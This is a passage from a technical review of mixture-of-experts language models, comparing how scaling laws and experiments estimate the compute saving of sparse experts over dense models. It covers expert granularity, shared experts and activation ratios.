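The multiplier at 10 billion parameters is close to the twofold saving that Artetxe and colleagues measured at a similar size. The multiplier reaches 1 when the slope b + c log N reaches zero, at N = 10^(−b/c). Beyond that size, adding experts does not lower the loss. Clark and colleagues estimated this cutoff at 937 billion parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH.

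#### How firm the cutoff was

The S-BASE cutoff is about 700 times the size of the largest model in the main series, and it is very sensitive to small changes in the coefficients. With the coefficients rounded as published, 10^(−b/c) is 1 trillion for S-BASE, 32 billion for RL-R and 215 billion for HASH. The rounding changes two of the three cutoffs by more than a factor of two and reverses their order.

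Clark and colleagues knew of this sensitivity and ran a partial check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 experts and the RL-R router, somewhat differently from their other models. After 100 billion tokens, it clearly outperformed a dense model of the same size. They calculated that if b had been lower by 0.01, the cutoff would have been at 9 billion parameters, and this model should have had almost no advantage.

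"Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models" still recommended experts for any model of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the range it had tested, and expected the benefit to last beyond 900 billion. It also suggested that better routers could reduce c, the coefficient for how quickly the benefit of adding experts shrinks as models grow. The S-BASE router had the smallest c and held its advantage best at larger sizes.

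### ST-MoE: too many experts, unstable training and weak fine-tuning

In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph, Bello and colleagues at Google studied why sparse models were hard to use even when they saved compute. They advised against very large numbers of experts because the extra benefit shrinks quickly beyond about 256, or once fewer than 1 percent of the experts run on each token. They based this advice more on earlier experiments, including those of Clark and colleagues, than on new measurements. The S-BASE formula gives a more gradual decline. For a model with N = 1 billion, doubling the experts from 4 to 8 lowers the loss by 1.6 percent, and doubling them from 256 to 512 lowers it by 0.9 percent. Hardware was another reason to limit the number of experts, because each additional expert on a chip means more weights to load from memory for the same amount of arithmetic.

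Zoph and colleagues still measured a large saving with 32 experts. After 100 billion tokens, a sparse model that used as much computation per token as their "Large" dense model had a slightly lower loss than a dense model about three times the size of "Large".

Instability was a more immediate obstacle. Two of six runs of the same 32-expert model, differing only in random seed, were unstable. Most remedies made the model worse. Zoph and colleagues traced much of the trouble to rounding in the router, where exponentials magnify small errors. In a 16-bit format, a score of 128.5 rounds to 128. If ten other experts have scores of 128, that rounding cuts the favoured expert's weight from 0.142 to 0.091. Their router z-loss adds a penalty for large scores: 0.001 times the average over tokens of (log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ))², where hⱼ is the score for expert j. All three runs with the penalty were stable,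 and their quality was slightly better than without it.

Fine-tuning had also gone badly for sparse models. Artetxe and colleagues found that it lowered their 207-billion-parameter sparse model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, from 70.5 to 42.2, while it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter dense model's score from 58.4 to 74.1. But they had fine-tuned the sparse models with the same settings as the dense ones.

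Zoph and colleagues showed that those settings matter. Sparse models did better with smaller batches and higher learning rates, while nearly the opposite worked best for dense models. Overfitting remained a problem on small tasks. On a task with 250 training examples, the sparse model learned the examples faster than the dense model but did worse on new ones. On another with over 100,000 examples, it did better on both the training examples and new ones. With suitable settings, a sparse model averaged 87.4 on SuperGLUE, compared with 85.1 for a dense model that used about the same amount of arithmetic. A larger sparse model, with 269 billion total parameters and the arithmetic of a 32-billion-parameter dense model, set a record of 91.2. The poor fine-tuning results were therefore mostly due to the settings, and they are little evidence of whether sparse pretraining saves less at scale.

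### The models that stayed dense

Many of the best-known language models of 2022 and 2023 were dense, including PaLM from Google, Chinchilla from DeepMind, BLOOM from an international research collaboration, and OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2 from Meta. Meta kept building dense flagship models after its own researchers had measured a twofold saving from sparse experts at 13 billion parameters.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced Chinchilla and shares several authors with the DeepMind routing study, notes that the computational benefit of sparse models seems to diminish at very large sizes. The paper makes this remark in a review of other architectures and does not give it as the reason for Chinchilla's design. It adds that Clark and colleagues may have underestimated the benefit of experts because they used a fixed number of training tokens.

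### What a fixed number of tokens does to the comparison

Every model in the DeepMind series was trained on 130 billion tokens, or about 8,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and 100 for the largest. A model at the S-BASE cutoff would have 0.14 tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 19 trillion tokens, so no developer would train a model that large on only 130 billion. Clark and colleagues noted that their values held only for 130 billion tokens and that the cutoff should rise with longer training. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares six scaling laws for sparse models, and the one from Clark and colleagues is the only one that leaves out the amount of data.

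An invented example shows how a fixed token count can create a ceiling. Suppose the removable part of the loss is again the sum of a size term and a data term. At equal active size, experts lower the size term by 20 percent because they add capacity, but raise the data term by 20 percent because each expert learns from only some of the tokens. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the size term by 0.75, and each tenfold increase in tokens does the same to the data term.

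| Active parameters | Dense, fixed tokens | Sparse, fixed tokens | Dense, tokens grow with size | Sparse, tokens grow with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 10 billion | 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 100 billion | 0.56 + 0.50 = 1.06 | 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 1 trillion | 0.42 + 0.50 = 0.92 | 0.34 + 0.60 = 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

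When the number of training tokens is fixed, the sparse model's advantage in the size term shrinks as the models grow, while its disadvantage in the data term stays at 0.10, so the dense model eventually overtakes it. When tokens grow in step with parameters, the sparse model's removable loss is 7 percent lower than the dense model's at every size. The architecture is the same in both cases, so the limit on the sparse model's advantage comes from fixing the number of tokens.

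Tian and colleagues made this objection to the DeepMind result in 2025. Since a compute-optimal sparse model trains on more tokens than a dense one, a fixed dataset is likely to leave sparse models under-trained by comparison. Their allocation formulas, combined with the usual 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, give a rough idea of where this happens:

| Training tokens | Best dense size | Best sparse size |
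|---|---|---|
| 130 billion, as in the DeepMind study | 6.3 billion | 2.0 billion active |
| 300 billion, as in the Meta study | 17 billion | 4.8 billion active |

These figures are only a guide because they come from different training data and a less sparse layout. They suggest that the objection applies to Meta's largest sparse model, which had roughly 9 billion active parameters and was trained on too few tokens for that size. The 13-billion-parameter dense model was trained on enough tokens. The training schedule may therefore explain at least part of the fall from a fourfold to a twofold saving.

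The objection applies less well to the DeepMind measurements. The models in the main series had at most 1.3 billion active parameters, so by these estimates even the sparse ones were trained on more than enough tokens. The benefit of experts still fell as the models grew. But tokens per parameter also fell, by a factor of about 80, so the effects of model size and tokens per parameter cannot be separated in the main series.

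Direct evidence on whether sparse models gain more from longer training is mixed. When Clark and colleagues trained some of their smallest models on four times as many tokens, the loss fell by 0.05 for the dense model and by 0.07 for the version with 512 experts, which is consistent with the objection. Yun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models*, varied the number of tokens from 2.5 billion to 20 billion and found that the gain from extra experts stayed the same. They still needed the interaction between model size and number of experts to fit their results. Their models were small, however, with at most 32 experts and at most 730 million parameters in the underlying dense model.

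It is also uncertain whether training on too few tokens would make a sparse model worse than a dense one or only narrow the gap between them. In the invented example, the dense model can overtake only because experts raise the data term. The optimal-allocation result does not require experts to raise the data term, since lowering the size term is enough to shift the best balance toward more tokens. Krajewski and colleagues argue that dense models do overtake when both kinds are badly under-trained, and that this explains the DeepMind cutoff, but their own fitted formulas do not show dense models overtaking. The data term is 30.8/D^0.147 for sparse models and 26.7/D^0.127 for dense ones, where D is the number of tokens, so the sparse term is smaller once D exceeds about 1,300. At 130 billion tokens, the formulas predict a lower loss for the sparse model at every size.

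The fixed token count is therefore a good reason to reject the cutoff as a forecast, but it may not explain all of the measured decline. Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both let training length vary with the budget and found that the advantage grew with scale, but they also made other changes. Tian and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each budget, and Krajewski and colleagues allowed experts to be smaller than an ordinary feed-forward block, which neither Meta nor DeepMind had tried.

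## 2024: many small experts and shared experts

The sparse transformers from GShard to ST-MoE used experts as large as an ordinary feed-forward block and sent each token to one or two of them. In 2024, researchers began to split experts into smaller ones and send each token to more of them, which barely changes the amount of arithmetic. In most tests, models with these smaller experts needed between a fifth and a half less training compute than sparse models with full-sized experts. One study also forecast a roughly 20-fold compute saving over dense models that would grow with the training budget, but its training runs were small.

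Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is a well-known model with large experts. Each layer has eight experts, and the router picks two, an activation ratio of 25 percent. Cai and colleagues report that Mixtral, with 13 billion active parameters, equals or outperforms the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on various benchmarks. Mistral and Meta trained on different data, so this comparison does not give a compute multiplier. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that Mixtral's router can choose only 28 different pairs of experts in each layer.

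### DeepSeekMoE: smaller experts, some of them always on

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that large experts waste parameters in two ways. When a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each receives very varied tokens and must store unrelated knowledge in the same weights. Different experts also learn the same common knowledge, because tokens of every kind require it.

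To make experts more specialised, the paper cuts them up at equal cost:

1. Start with 16 full-sized experts, of which the router picks 2.
2. Reduce each expert's hidden width to a quarter, which reduces its parameters and its arithmetic to a quarter as well.
3. Use 64 experts instead of 16, so that the layer stores as many parameters as before.
4. Let the router pick 8 instead of 2, so that each token gets as much arithmetic as before.

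Splitting each of 16 experts into quarters, and choosing 8 of the 64 quarters instead of 2 of the 16 experts, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to 4,426,165,368. The only drawback is a little extra arithmetic in the router. An expert's output is a sum of separate contributions from its hidden units (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025, *Mixture of Neuron Experts*), so a router that always picked the same four quarters together, with equal weights, would reproduce the original expert. The router can also combine quarters from different experts.

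To avoid storing the same common knowledge in several experts, the paper also makes some experts shared, so that they run on every token. The router picks correspondingly fewer of the others, which keeps the computation per token the same. With one shared expert, it picks 7 of the remaining 63, which leaves about 553 million combinations, an eighth as many as before.

#### What each change contributed

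Dai and colleagues tested the changes on models with 2 billion total and 0.3 billion active parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Adding one shared expert to a GShard-style layer improved most benchmark scores. Splitting each expert into two and then four smaller ones raised the overall score each time. The number of shared experts hardly affected the loss on the Pile, which was 1.808 with one, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four.

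Switching off the shared expert in the finished model and running one more routed expert in its place raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. This shows how much the model relied on its shared expert, but a model trained without one would have learned to work without it. A test of the routed experts is more informative because it involved training a new model. With one shared expert and only three routed experts per token, half the usual active expert parameters, that model still outperformed the GShard-style model.

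The GShard-style model had a loss of 1.867, compared with 1.808 for DeepSeekMoE. To match DeepSeekMoE, it needed experts 1.5 times as large, which raised its FLOPs per token by 35 percent. At this size, combining many small experts with shared experts therefore gives a compute multiplier of 1.35 over the GShard-style design. At 13 billion total parameters, DeepSeekMoE beat the enlarged GShard-style model on eight of ten benchmarks.

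#### Comparisons with dense models

Dai and colleagues also compared their models with dense ones trained on the same number of tokens. In every row below, the sparse model's loss is lower than the dense model's or about equal to it.

| Sparse model | Training tokens | Dense model | Share of dense compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B total, 0.3B active | 100 billion | about 2B | 17.5% | 5.7 |
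| 16B total, 2.8B active | 2 trillion | 6.9B | 40.5% | 2.5 |
| 145B total, 22.2B active | 245 billion | 67.4B | 28.5% | 3.5 |
| 142B total, 12.2B active | 245 billion | 67.4B | 18.2% | 5.5 |

The training recipes differ too much for the multipliers to show a trend with size. The 67-billion-parameter dense model was trained on only 3.6 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, the Chinchilla rule gives about 29 billion parameters and 575 billion tokens, and a model trained that way should reach a lower loss. The last two multipliers are therefore probably too high, and Dai and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. In the smallest comparison, the dense model was oddly shaped, with feed-forward blocks 16 times the normal size but ordinary attention layers. The comparison at 16 billion parameters is the closest to how developers train models, and it gives the lowest multiplier.

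Models with similar losses also differed in skill. The 16-billion-parameter model correctly answered 64.8 percent of TriviaQA's factual questions, compared with 59.7 percent for the dense model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it scored 45.0 and the dense model scored 48.2. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower MMLU score to the model's small attention layers, which have 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 2.5 billion in the dense model.

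Small experts also allow looser load balancing. When a chip holds many experts, only their combined load affects its speed. Strict balance between individual experts makes the model worse, so for the 145-billion-parameter model the researchers put most of the penalty on imbalance between chips (a weight of 0.05) and little on imbalance between experts (0.003). In the 16-billion-parameter model, they made experts no smaller than a quarter of the full size, because chips process very small experts inefficiently. The 145-billion-parameter model has experts an eighth of the full size, and DeepSeek kept using small experts in later models such as DeepSeek-V3.

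### A scaling law that includes expert size

Krajewski and colleagues made expert size a variable in a scaling law. They define granularity as

G = hidden width of an ordinary feed-forward block / hidden width of one expert,

where an ordinary block is four times as wide as the model's vectors. Full-sized experts have G = 1, and quarter-sized experts have G = 4. Each token goes to G experts, so the arithmetic in the experts stays constant.

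The researchers trained over 100 models with granularities from 1 to 16. Every expert layer held 64 times as many parameters as an ordinary block. The models had 3 million to 85 million active parameters, and training lasted for 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. The fitted formula is

L(N, D, G) = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β,

with c = 0.47, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1, α = 0.115, b = 30.8 and β = 0.147. D is the number of tokens and N the number of total parameters. (*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* restates the formula with N as active parameters, but only total parameters reproduce the losses that Krajewski and colleagues list.)

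Granularity appears only in the size term, because additional tokens helped models of every granularity about equally. Finer experts therefore have the same effect as a larger model, and the formula gives the size of that effect:

| Granularity | g/G^γ + a | Same effect as multiplying parameters by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| unlimited | 18.1 | 2.6 |

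Quarter-sized experts already bring a large part of the possible gain, and no granularity can be worth more than a 2.6-fold increase in parameters.

The router limits the gain further. It has to score every expert, so its arithmetic grows with granularity. By the paper's count, the router's arithmetic as a fraction of the rest of the model's is 14 × 64 × G / (72 × width). With G = 16, that is 52 percent for vectors of width 384 but only 5 percent for width 4,096. In a timed test at width 384, G = 8 gave the best results, and the overhead of G = 16 outweighed its benefit. Finer experts are more practical in larger models, so the recommended granularity rises with the training budget, from 8 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 16 at 2 × 10²⁰ and 64 at 6 × 10²⁴. The fitted experiments did not cover values above 16, and a separate test of G = 64 on a model of width 256 gave worse results.

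#### Where the 20-fold saving comes from

The formula's best-known result is the forecast of a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOPs and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. The published coefficients make it possible to separate the contribution of small experts from that of sparsity itself:

| Sparse budget | Saving over dense | With full-sized experts | Further factor from small experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 22× | 11× | 1.9× |
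| 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 34× | 15× | 2.3× |

Full-sized experts would also give most of the forecast saving. The second total falls short of 40 because the published coefficients are rounded, which shows how sensitive the forecast is to small changes in them.

Even the 20-fold figure is an extrapolation. The study's largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, while a dense model with 20 times the compute of a 10²⁰-FLOP run would use 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a hundred times as much.

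The predicted growth in the saving is even less certain. In compute-optimal training, the removable loss falls with compute as C^(−s), where s = αβ/(α + β). The fitted values of s are 0.0645 for sparse models and 0.0632 for dense ones, a difference of 2 percent. Krajewski and colleagues checked the sparse formula by refitting it without the 20 percent of runs with the lowest loss, and they describe the result as almost unchanged. But the refitted coefficients give s = 0.0628, slightly below the dense value, so the saving with full-sized experts would no longer grow. A smaller set of runs, with expert layers 16 times the size of an ordinary block, gives 0.0715, which would make the saving grow much faster than forecast. These experiments are too small to establish how the saving changes over five orders of magnitude of compute.

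### Tests with larger models and longer training

Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa (2025), in *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters*, tested small experts in models of a more realistic size, using Nvidia's training software. They compared layers of 8 full-sized experts with layers of 64 experts an eighth as large (G = 8). The models had 56 billion total parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

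| Experts per token | Active parameters | Validation loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8, as in Switch | 10.7 billion | 1.811 | 57.3 |
| 8 of 64 | 10.7 billion | 1.779 | 59.0 |
| 2 of 8, as in Mixtral | 17.1 billion | 1.780 | 58.8 |
| 16 of 64 | 17.1 billion | 1.757 | 60.5 |

The model that used 8 of 64 small experts matched the Mixtral-style model while using 37 percent fewer active parameters, a multiplier of about 1.6. This multiplier excludes the router's arithmetic and holds only if chips run both designs equally efficiently. The study included no dense models, so it did not test the 20-fold forecast.

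Tests on smaller models, with 11 billion total parameters, showed that the benefit depends on the length of training. The table gives the percentage of training steps that each design saved in reaching the Switch-style model's final loss.

| Experts per token | 25 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 64 | 21.6% | 27.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 of 8 | 34.5% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
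| 16 of 64 | 24.6% | 32.8% | 39.4% |

When the computation per token equaled that of two full-sized experts, models with small experts performed worse than those with large ones after 25 billion training tokens, equally well after 50 billion and better after 100 billion. This conflicts with the 2024 formula, in which the benefit of granularity does not depend on the number of training tokens. The researchers suggest that the router needs time to learn. Early in training, it gave most of the weight to a single expert and only gradually used the others.

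The order of two steps in the router mattered almost as much as expert size. The router can apply the softmax to all the scores and then pick the best experts, or it can pick the experts first and apply the softmax only to their scores, so that their weights sum to one. At 50 billion tokens, with the softmax first, the model that used 16 of 64 small experts had a loss of 2.194, worse than the 2.175 of the model that used 2 of 8 larger ones. With the selection first, the small experts did slightly better, at 2.166 against 2.168.

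Muennighoff and colleagues, who built OLMoE at the Allen Institute for AI, found steeply diminishing returns from using more, smaller experts. Moving from 1 of 8 experts to 4 of 32, with the same compute, improved scores on HellaSwag and MMLU by around 10 percent after 130 billion tokens. Moving on to 8 of 64 added only 1 to 2 percent, although the number of possible combinations rose from 35,960 to 4.4 billion, so the number of combinations is a poor predictor of the gain. For OLMoE's compute budget, the 2024 formula gives 256 experts. The team kept to 64, partly because the formula assumes compute-optimal training and OLMoE was trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. This layout produced the threefold saving in FLOPs over a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

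The team also tested whether a sparse model can reuse the compute already spent on a dense one. They copied each feed-forward block of a dense model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, into eight experts and continued training. A sparse model trained from scratch caught up with the converted model after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the dense model's training. An earlier study had found that catching up took 120 percent of the dense model's training. The team planned to train OLMoE on 5 trillion tokens, so starting from a dense model would have helped little, and they trained it from scratch.

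### Up to a million experts

He (2024) carried the idea much further with PEER, a layer that Cheng and colleagues describe as having up to one million experts. At a width of 1,024, an ordinary router for a million experts would need about a billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the dense block that the layer replaces. Such a layer therefore needs a more efficient way to find the right experts.

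Cheng and colleagues object that very fine experts also increase communication between chips. They keep the experts at their usual size and select hidden units within them. The router picks experts as usual. Each chosen expert then calculates a gate value for every hidden unit, keeps the units with the largest values and skips the remaining arithmetic for the others. This adds no router parameters. The idea came from tests on existing sparse models, where removing up to 60 percent of the parameters in use barely lowered scores.

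In a comparison of models with 2.8 billion total and 0.55 billion active parameters, their design averaged 53.3 on ten benchmarks, against 50.8 for an ordinary expert layer. About two fifths of the gain came from one benchmark, WNLI, so the typical improvement may be smaller than the 2.5-point average.

### Whether finer is always better

Tian and colleagues found that making experts finer lowers the loss only up to a point, whereas the 2024 scaling law implies that it always does if the router's compute is ignored. They varied the number of experts from 64 to 512 at constant compute, for budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as the experts became finer. The best granularity was around 12 and hardly changed with the budget.

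Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of granularity. Krajewski and colleagues define it as four times the model's width divided by the expert's hidden width. Tian and colleagues use twice the model's width, so the same expert has half the granularity in their later paper.

| Expert's hidden width | Krajewski and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
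| 4 × model width | 1 | 0.5 | full-sized experts |
| 1/2 | 8 | 4 | OLMoE and the 56-billion-parameter test |
| 1/4 | 16 | 8 | finest experts in the 2024 fit |
| 1/6 | 24 | 12 | best value on the U-shaped curve |
| 1/8 | 32 | 16 | finest experts in the 2025 study |

The runs behind the 2024 formula therefore stopped before the point where Tian and colleagues found that the loss began to rise. Experts in the later study have three weight matrices instead of two, however, and its best expert has about as many parameters as the smallest in the 2024 fit, even though the widths differ. Where the two studies overlap, they roughly agree. Reducing an expert's hidden width from the model's full width to a quarter of it reduces compute by a factor of 1.3 in the 2024 formula, before router costs, and 1.4 in the formula Tian and colleagues fitted for the multiplier.

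The two studies also used different learning rates. Krajewski and colleagues used a maximum of 0.0002 in every run, while Tian and colleagues used tuned rates of 0.0011 to 0.0015 for runs of similar size and batch size. A learning rate that is too low could distort the comparisons between granularities and with dense models, though neither study measured by how much. Tian and colleagues also point out that the 2024 models were sparser, using 1 in 64 of their expert parameters on each token, compared with 1 in 32 in their own models. This helps explain why the 2024 paper forecast savings above 20-fold while theirs were usually below 10-fold, but it doesn't explain the shape of the curve.

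Routing balance probably affects how performance changes with granularity. When Tian and colleagues weakened the balancing penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the best granularity fell from about 12 to between 6 and 8. A router that distributes tokens badly cannot make good use of many specialised experts. Krajewski and colleagues let each expert choose a fixed number of tokens, which guarantees perfect balance and should, by the same reasoning, favour finer experts.

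That method is hard to use in a finished language model, because the model generates text one token at a time and there is no batch from which to select tokens for each expert. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it ran about 20 percent faster but gave worse results for the same number of tokens. The conditions in the later study are therefore closer to those of released models.

The upward part of the U is very shallow. At an activation ratio of 3.1 percent, the formula fitted by Tian and colleagues gives a multiplier 38 percent higher at a granularity of 12 than at 2, but the multiplier varies by only about 1 percent between 8 and 16. Within that range, a developer can choose the expert size that runs fastest on the available chips with almost no reduction in the multiplier.

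### One shared expert or none

Studies disagree on whether shared experts help. Tian and colleagues ran 12 experts on each token and varied how many were shared, from none to ten. Two shared experts worked best in training runs of up to about 10²⁰ FLOPs, and one worked best in larger runs. Using none was usually somewhat worse. They recommend one shared expert for large training runs.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model that routed each token to 4 of 32 experts with one that had a shared expert and routed each token to 3 of the other 31. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse, and OLMoE has none. They suggest that a shared expert removes too much flexibility, since it cuts the number of possible combinations of experts by almost 90 percent. But DeepSeekMoE and Tian and colleagues both found that a shared expert helped, even though it cut the combinations by the same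 proportion in DeepSeekMoE and by about 95 percent in the design Tian and colleagues recommended.

The fraction of computation used by the shared expert may explain more. The shared expert made up a quarter of the active experts in the OLMoE test and a twelfth in the design that Tian and colleagues recommend. However, Dai and colleagues saw almost no change in loss when they raised the fraction from an eighth to a half. Their three losses were within 0.005 of one another, less than a tenth of the gap between DeepSeekMoE and the GShard-style model.

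## 2025: scaling laws for how sparse a model should be

Lowering the activation ratio changes the compute multiplier far more than using smaller experts or shared experts, which have modest effects. In 2025, researchers at Apple, Ant Group and Moonshot AI each measured how the loss changes when a model stores more experts without running more of them on each token. All three groups found that the loss kept falling as the activation ratio dropped to about 2 percent or less. Their estimates of how much compute this saves differ, and studies from 2024 to 2026 conflict on whether the saving grows with the training budget.

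### Loss at a fixed training budget

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget they varied the total number of parameters, N, and the share of experts inactive on each token, S, which ran from 0 (a dense model) to 98 percent. Models with fewer active parameters received more training tokens to keep compute equal within each budget.

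They then fitted the losses at each compute budget with a quadratic function of log N and −log(1 − S). For a given sparsity S, the best model size N is the one with the lowest fitted loss. Sparse and dense models could therefore each have their own best split of compute between model size and training tokens, which was not possible in the 2021 and 2022 studies because they fixed the number of tokens.

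At every compute budget, the best total size rose with sparsity, while the best active size and the loss fell. In the curves for 10²¹ FLOPs, the best dense model has about 2.9 billion parameters, while the best model with 95 percent of its experts inactive has about 1.3 billion active parameters. By the usual formula for training compute, the dense model would train on about 57 billion tokens and the sparse one on about 130 billion.

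As a check, the researchers fitted a separate curve of loss against size for each budget and level of sparsity, and saw the same trends. Based on these curves, a dense model needs about 3 times as much compute to match the loss of a sparse model that runs one expert in eight, and 6 to 7 times as much to match one that runs one in 32. The paper does not list these compute multipliers. They are approximate because they come from reading a graph and interpolating between the levels of sparsity that the researchers trained.

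More sparsity always helped only when the total number of parameters could grow. With the total fixed, raising sparsity reduces the number of active parameters, and the best level of sparsity depends on the model's size and the training budget. For models with up to about 500 million total parameters, a dense model was best at most budgets. The best sparsity was higher for larger models. At a given total size, it fell as the training budget grew, since there was enough compute to do more arithmetic on each token.

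All runs used batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 2.1 million tokens, which may have slightly favoured the sparse models. Tian and colleagues later found that sparse models do best with larger batches than dense ones at large compute budgets, so a shared batch size probably suits one kind of model better than the other.

The measured trend is also better supported than the formula Abnar and colleagues fitted to predict loss from N, S and the number of tokens. The formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the runs used to fit it, but only 68 percent in the test runs they had held back, at 98 percent sparsity. In 2026, Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon found the same three trends at five budgets in models with a shared expert and up to 98 percent of their parameters inactive.

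### What an equal drop in loss implies for the multiplier

Abnar and colleagues found that the slope of loss against sparsity was the same at every budget, and concluded that the benefit of sparsity does not diminish as the budget grows. A short calculation shows that the benefit would increase with the budget if it were measured in compute.

Suppose the removable part of a dense model's loss is kC^(−s) at a budget of C, and that a sparse design lowers the loss by the same amount, Δ, at every budget. To match it, a dense model needs m times the compute, where

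k(mC)^(−s) = kC^(−s) − Δ.

Solving for the multiplier gives

m = (1 − Δ / kC^(−s))^(−1/s).

As C grows, kC^(−s) shrinks, so Δ becomes a larger share of it and m rises. In the invented example below, the dense model's removable loss is 0.9 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and falls by 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The sparse design always lowers the loss by 0.1. The last column shows the gap in loss needed at each budget to keep the multiplier at 2.1.

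| Budget (FLOPs) | Removable dense loss | Multiplier with a gap of 0.1 | Gap that keeps the multiplier at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.29 | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.90 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| 10²¹ | 0.63 | 3.1 | 0.07 |
| 10²² | 0.44 | 5.3 | 0.05 |
| 10²³ | 0.31 | 12.5 | 0.03 |

Equal slopes, which keep the gap in loss constant, can describe only a limited range of compute budgets. Just above 10²⁶ FLOPs in this example, the gap would exceed any further reduction possible in a dense model's loss, so no amount of compute would let the dense model match the MoE model.

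The largest budget in the Apple study is 33 times the smallest. If the multiplier were constant, the gap in the example would shrink by about 42 percent over that range. A change that large should have been visible, so the equal slopes are evidence that the multiplier was growing. They are weak evidence for any particular rate of growth, because a shrinkage of 10 or 20 percent would be easy to miss when comparing curves by eye.

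### A formula for the multiplier

Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, trained over 300 models and fitted a formula to the compute multiplier. In their tests of the activation ratio, each token went to two routed experts and one shared expert, while the number of routed experts rose from 2 to 256. The arithmetic in the experts stayed the same. At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the lowest activation ratio tested gave the lowest loss. They report that ratio as 0.8 percent, which excludes the shared expert; including it would make the ratio 1.2 percent.

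The researchers trained each model on more than three times its compute-optimal number of tokens, to imitate how developers train models for release. They fitted a curve of loss against compute for each design, then compared the curves at equal loss to obtain multipliers.

Their combined formula is

EL = Â^(a + d·log C + γ(log G)² + β·log G).

EL is the compute multiplier, C is the sparse model's training budget in FLOPs, and G is granularity as the paper defines it. Â is very nearly the activation ratio A plus 0.0163. The fitted coefficients are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117.

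The paper does not state the bases of the logarithms. Base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce its forecast of a multiplier just above 7 and give a best granularity of about 11, close to the 12 the researchers observed. Natural logarithms for both would give multipliers in the thousands.

#### Two designs worked through

For a model that runs 3.1 percent of its experts, with a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the calculation is as follows:

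1. Â = 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473.
2. The budget contributes 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444 to the exponent.
3. The base-2 logarithm of 12 is 3.585, so granularity contributes 0.0167 × 3.585² − 0.117 × 3.585 = −0.205.
4. The multiplier is 0.0473^(−0.649) = 7.2.

Because Â is less than one, a more negative exponent gives a larger multiplier. A model that runs 25 percent of its experts, with a granularity of 2, has Â = 0.266 and an exponent of −0.544 at the same budget, so its multiplier is only 2.1.

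The next table gives the results of the same calculation for other activation ratios and budgets, with granularity still at 12. The last column shows the factor by which each halving of the activation ratio multiplies the saving at 10²² FLOPs.

| Activation ratio | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOPs | At 10²² | At 10²⁴ | Gain from the last halving, at 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | |
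| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.51× |
| 6.25% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 1.46× |
| 3.1% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 11.5 | 1.39× |
| 1.6% | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 | 1.30× |
| 0.8% | 6.4 | 11.2 | 19.8 | 1.20× |
| approaching 0 | 7.7 | 14.5 | 27.1 | |

Each halving of the activation ratio brings a smaller gain than the one before. An activation ratio of 1.8 percent gives a multiplier of 8.9 at 10²² FLOPs, and no ratio can give more than about 14.5, because Â never falls below 0.0163. This ceiling is built into the formula. Tian and colleagues borrowed the adjustment from Clark and colleagues' 2022 scaling law, in which the benefit of more experts also levels off. The sparsest models Tian and colleagues trained had activation ratios near 1 percent, where the multiplier is still well below the ceiling, so the data are weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

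#### How far the formula reaches beyond its data

The study describes runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, although its list of models allows up to 6 × 10²⁰ for the largest. At 3 × 10²⁰, the formula gives the first worked design a multiplier of 5.1. The multiplier of 7.2 at 10²² FLOPs is extrapolated to 33 times the compute of the largest run described, and the multiplier of 11.5 at 10²⁴ to more than 3,000 times.

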